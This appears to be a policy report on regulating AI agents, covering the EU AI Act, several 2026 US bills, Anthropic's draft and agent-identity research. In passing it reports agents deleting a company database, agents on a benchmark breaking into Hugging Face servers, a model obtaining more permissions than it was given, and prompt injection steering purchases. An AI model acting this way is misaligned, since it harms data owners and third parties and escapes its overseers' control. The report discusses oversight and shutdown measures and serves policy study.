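The United States has no federal law written for agents. According to MeriTalk, federal oversight of the most advanced models relies mainly on Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026. Developers can choose to let the government assess a model for security risks up to 30 days before release.

LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose transparency and incident-reporting duties on the largest developers. The Illinois legislature has passed a bill that also requires independent audits, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A developer could comply with all three measures even if a customer gave its model the password to a live database.

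The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has no separate category for agents. Its strictest ordinary duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which it defines by what they are for. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk, but a coding agent connected to a company's live database usually isn't, even if it could destroy a lot of data.

The Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. The people overseeing them must be able to override the output and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control. The Act also requires attention to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, which is probably wise because people readily approve dangerous requests.

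Most of these duties were supposed to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

Another part of the Act already applies to developers of general-purpose models, and those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice helps them comply. It lists a model's access to tools and physical systems as a source of risk to consider, but lets the developer decide what to do about it.

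A revised EU directive also makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software, including AI, even if the victim can't prove negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not data used for professional purposes. A family might therefore have a claim if their agent deleted their photographs, but a company in PocketOS's position would not.

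### Three bills and a company's draft

Members of Congress introduced three relevant bills between July and September 2026, and Anthropic has reportedly shown lawmakers a draft of its own. None of the four had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Sabin reported in September that AI bills had made little progress during the session (*New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

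| Proposal | Who has to comply | Limits on what an agent may touch | Records and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House, July) | Companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from very large AI systems | None in advance; the government could order a shutdown after an incident | Incident report within 15 days |
| AI AGENT Act (Senate, details from the June draft) | Providers of consumers' agents, and platforms with more than 50 million American customers | Only what the user has delegated, and never more than the user could do | Real-time record of the agent's actions, available to the user |
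| Stop Rogue AI Act (House, September) | Federal agencies and contractors; voluntary for most others | Standards for allowing, denying and revoking access | Continuous inventory of agents, and tamper-proof logs |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Developers of advanced models | None; a court could suspend a model | Report to the government within 72 hours of an assessment that finds an imminent risk |

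### The power to shut a model down

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things. The bill's sponsors are Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican.

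A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. The Office of Rep. Lieu describes the bill as establishing a graduated response, but the U.S. House of Representatives text only directs the department to consider requiring one.

A shutdown would not help a company like PocketOS, whose database disappeared in nine seconds. It is more useful against an attack that lasts for days, like the one on Hugging Face in July. But the bill might not have covered that attack, because it excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were working on a benchmark. A lawyer could argue that breaking into another company's servers is not part of any structured test, but Congress could settle the matter by excluding only events that stay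 inside the test environment.

The definition may be too broad for incidents outside tests. It includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, and sets no minimum level of damage. Read literally, it might require a company to report an agent that deleted a few files to make room for its work. Thousands of such reports would make the serious ones harder to find.

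The bill would require the department to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move essential work to a backup or an earlier model. This partly addresses the worry that people could come to depend on agents so much that they become as hard to switch off as the electric grid, though somebody would still have to build and test the backup.

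### A right to send an agent

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on 21 July. Unlike the other bills, it would increase agents' access to large websites. Its main purpose is to promote competition. A shopper on Amazon, for example, could choose an independent agent over Amazon's.

The June discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), sets out how this would work:

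1. The agent's provider registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator.
2. The user authorises the agent to do certain things on a platform.
3. The platform checks the authorisation and lets the agent in through an interface built for agents.
4. The agent keeps a record of what it does, and the user can revoke its access at any time.

The agent would have to protect the user's data, follow the user's directions and avoid foreseeable harm. Users couldn't waive these protections. The agent also couldn't pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission, which would close one of the indirect routes that make it hard to determine what an agent can reach.

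A separate entrance for agents improves safety because the platform knows it is dealing with an agent and can block it without locking out the user. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and appear to be the user. These agents are the most exposed to hidden instructions in web pages while signed in to someone's accounts.

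The draft would also let the FTC set the scope of agents' access in particular commercial settings, considering privacy, financial security and personal safety. The agency could presumably let an agent compare savings accounts but not withdraw money from them. Of the four proposals, this comes closest to a legal limit on what an agent may access.

The bill would also make it harder for a platform to start by giving agents no access and then widen it slowly. A platform could set security standards and turn away agents that failed them, but it would have to report each refusal to the FTC, and the agent's provider could appeal. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill leaves open how many more ways into a platform compulsory access would give attackers.

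It is also unclear who would pay for mistakes. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a far more expensive one than expected, the proposed legislation does not divide the loss among the user, the hotel, the platform and the agent's provider. Nor does it do so when a prompt injection causes the purchase. Under the June draft, the FTC could hold a provider responsible for a pattern of violations by its agents, but that wouldn't necessarily get an individual customer a refund.

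In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), law professor Ellen Goodman doubts that anyone could yet check whether an agent is loyal to its user, arguing that reliable records of why an agent acted are not available. Warner's draft would require only a record of the agent's actions, which a harness can produce today. But Goodman's objection still matters for the duty of loyalty, because a log may show that the agent bought the platform's own brand but not whether it misunderstood the user or favoured the platform.

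Legal requirements can push companies to develop better tools, so Goodman doesn't conclude that Congress should wait for them. She also worries about enforcement, because the Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. The FTC may therefore have less independence than the registration system relies on.

### An inventory of agents

U.S. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish standards for agents within a year of the bill becoming law.

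According to the Office of Rep. Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the standards would help organisations keep an up-to-date inventory of every agent on their systems and verify who built and runs each one. They would also help organisations monitor agents for prompt injection, data theft and behaviour outside approved limits, and revoke an agent's access at any time.

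Sabin reports that the bill's standards for AI agents would be voluntary for most organisations. The bill would press companies that bid for federal contracts to meet the standards, and would require federal agencies to build them into how they buy and use agents. In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), Gottheimer compares agents to cars without licence plates and overstates the bill's reach by saying it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country".

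Federal purchasing can still have a wide effect, since a supplier that adds a control for the government may sell the same product to everyone. An inventory of agents would also help a company whose staff or suppliers have connected agents without telling anyone, but it needs to include what each agent can reach. PocketOS knew about its agent but not what the token allowed, so a list of agents alone would have done little to help.

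The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and two providers of domain name services, Infoblox and GoDaddy. Infoblox praises the plan to build on the internet's existing domain name system. These companies know the subject well, but they could gain business from the standards.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic called on Congress in June to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block releases that pose catastrophic risks, according to Quartz (2026). Its framework would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

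The draft bill that Anthropic later gave lawmakers is known only from press reports. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relies on Politico's reporting, independent evaluators would periodically assess developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to suspend the model.

There would have to be a foreseeable risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The June framework had included a fourth danger, AI that speeds up the development of further AI.

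None of the accidents with ordinary agents described in earlier sections came close to these thresholds, and from what is publicly known, neither did the Hugging Face breach. Such high thresholds may be reasonable for a power as drastic as suspending a model, but they would make the bill a last resort against catastrophe, with no effect on most decisions about access.

Anthropic's draft also conflicts with the Kill Switch Act over who can act in an emergency. The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order a shutdown immediately, and the courts would review it afterwards. Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval first and would stop other federal departments from suspending a model under the framework. Requiring approval protects a company against a careless or political order, but it could delay a shutdown too long to stop a fast attack.

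The draft would let the developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The draft would also override some state rules on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, so those states could lose requirements they already have.

### NIST and other voluntary guidance

In February 2026, without waiting for Congress, NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. It covers security, identity and how agents work with other systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the initiative and planned sessions to hear from banks, health-care organisations and schools.

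The law firm Pillsbury describes a related NIST paper on identifying and authorising agents. Existing login systems are mostly built for accounts that belong to a person or to a program with a fixed job. Without a common standard for agents, each bank and software company would have to invent its own, and a user would have little chance of setting the same limit everywhere.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations choose suitable tasks for agents and limit each agent's tools, data and autonomy before using it. It also recommends that they decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, assign responsibility among everyone involved, and test and monitor the agent. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

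The American, Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies gave similar advice in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). They recommend starting with low-risk tasks and not giving agents broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The advice is not legally binding, but it is close to what supporters of early limits want and fits with the agencies' separate advice on industrial plants.

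International commitments are much less specific. In November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

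### Agent IDs, delegation and levels of autonomy

Many of these ideas appeared in research papers before lawmakers took them up. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to find out what agents are doing: identifiers that show when an agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. An identifier could also carry information about the underlying model and the person or company responsible for the agent.

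With a reliable identifier, the Department of Education would have known whom to contact after the attempt to break into its website. Instead, outside researchers had to work out whose agents were responsible. But an attacker can leave the identifier out, so a website also needs a rule for visitors without one. Logs also create a privacy problem, because a full record of an agent's work may reveal its user's health, finances and plans.

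*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) addresses who gave an agent permission to act. It builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "sign in with Google" buttons, and uses three digital tokens. One identifies the user and another the agent. The user signs the third, which links the other two and states what the agent may do and for how long.

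For a hotel booking, the third token might allow one reservation in New York for at most $300 a night. The hotel's website would check all three tokens and refuse a $900 room. Unlike an ordinary password, the third token shows what the user delegated. The token wouldn't stop a prompt injection that steered the agent to a bad hotel at $280, because that booking is within the permission.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and asks the agent for help. The agent consults an approver only about certain risky or difficult steps. An observer can watch and press an emergency stop, but does not take part.

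Some researchers argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. For example, they can keep a very capable model under close direction or let a weak one run unattended. An outside body could issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its design and surroundings. Having a person only watch the agent is enough in a sealed test system, but not when the agent has a company's payroll credentials. A new model or tool should require a new certificate, so that a stronger model doesn't automatically get the old one's permissions.

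### Authority or intelligence?

Most proposals for regulating advanced AI base their rules on the model or its developer. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in the House would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk reports and undergo outside audits. A revenue threshold is fairly easy to check and affects only a few companies, but it doesn't distinguish between a model that can only chat and one that can move money.

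In autumn 2026, writers on both the left and the right argued for closer attention to what agents are allowed to do. Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026) calls for enforceable limits on agents' authority, mandatory incident reports and independent evaluation before deployment. Julio Rivera, writing for the conservative site Human Events, also considers authority the important security question, but wants businesses to control it without a new regulatory framework.

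*Why we shouldn't regulate AI into submission* (Rivera, 2026) recommends giving agents separate identities, narrow access and short-lived credentials, and requiring human approval for large payments. Singapore's framework and the cyber agencies give much the same advice. Left and right therefore agree on much of the engineering but disagree about whether the law should require it.

Rivera's own evidence suggests that voluntary practice has not been enough. He cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions and 47% had reported a security incident involving an agent during the previous year. He notes that these rates aren't universal and that exceeding a permission may cause no harm. The argument for legal duties is strongest where the harm would fall on strangers, because organisations have the least self-interest in preventing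 it.

Regulating what a model is permitted to do has the advantage of covering open-weight models and weak models, since a weak model can delete a database as thoroughly as a strong one. But a rule that considers only the permissions a model was given will miss one that can obtain more, as GPT-6 Astra did on the AI Security Institute's test network. So regulators have to know how capable a model is to judge whether a restriction will work.

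### Objections to regulation

Businesses worry about the cost of compliance. Rivera argues that small firms can adopt basic controls without "an army of compliance officers", which suggests that a short list of required controls need not ruin them. An inventory of every agent, real-time monitoring and tamper-proof logs would be a bigger burden. The Kill Switch Act mostly avoids this problem by applying only to companies with very large revenues. The Stop Rogue AI Act could affect a small contractor with one coding agent, and the burden would depend heavily on whether NIST scaled its standards to the risk.

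Defining an agent is a harder problem. In 2024 a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on what an agent is and listed characteristics that make a system more or less agentic. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act defines its subject as a "software-based agent" that a user has authorised, which might include a simple script that reorders cat food every month. A definition this broad does more harm in a rule that makes the script's owner register with the FTC than in one that only caps automated payments, since the script can cause the same loss as a more capable agent.

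The Kill Switch Act's definition could also become outdated. It covers AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, equally powerful systems could fall below that threshold. The bill requires annual updates, which would help if the department kept up with them.

Enforcement is easiest where a regulator can inspect something. It can ask a federal contractor for its list of agents or a platform for its logs, but it cannot practically inspect every laptop running a downloaded model. A shutdown order would also do little against a model that thousands of people have copied. Rules for the owners of bank accounts, databases and machines would work better, because an agent still has to get past those owners.

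Critics also fear that American rules would mainly hold back American developers. Lawler told IANS that if the United States "taps the brakes while others floor it", it will end up with someone else's AI. For similar reasons, American officials pressed other G20 countries in September to take a hands-off approach.

This is a serious objection to pausing development or delaying releases, but a much weaker objection to limiting access. A rule that hospitals must know which agents are on their networks, and be able to cut them off, applies equally to American and Chinese models. It could help the developers whose agents are easiest to identify and restrict. Lawler seems to accept this distinction, since he sponsors a bill on controlling agents but opposes a pause.
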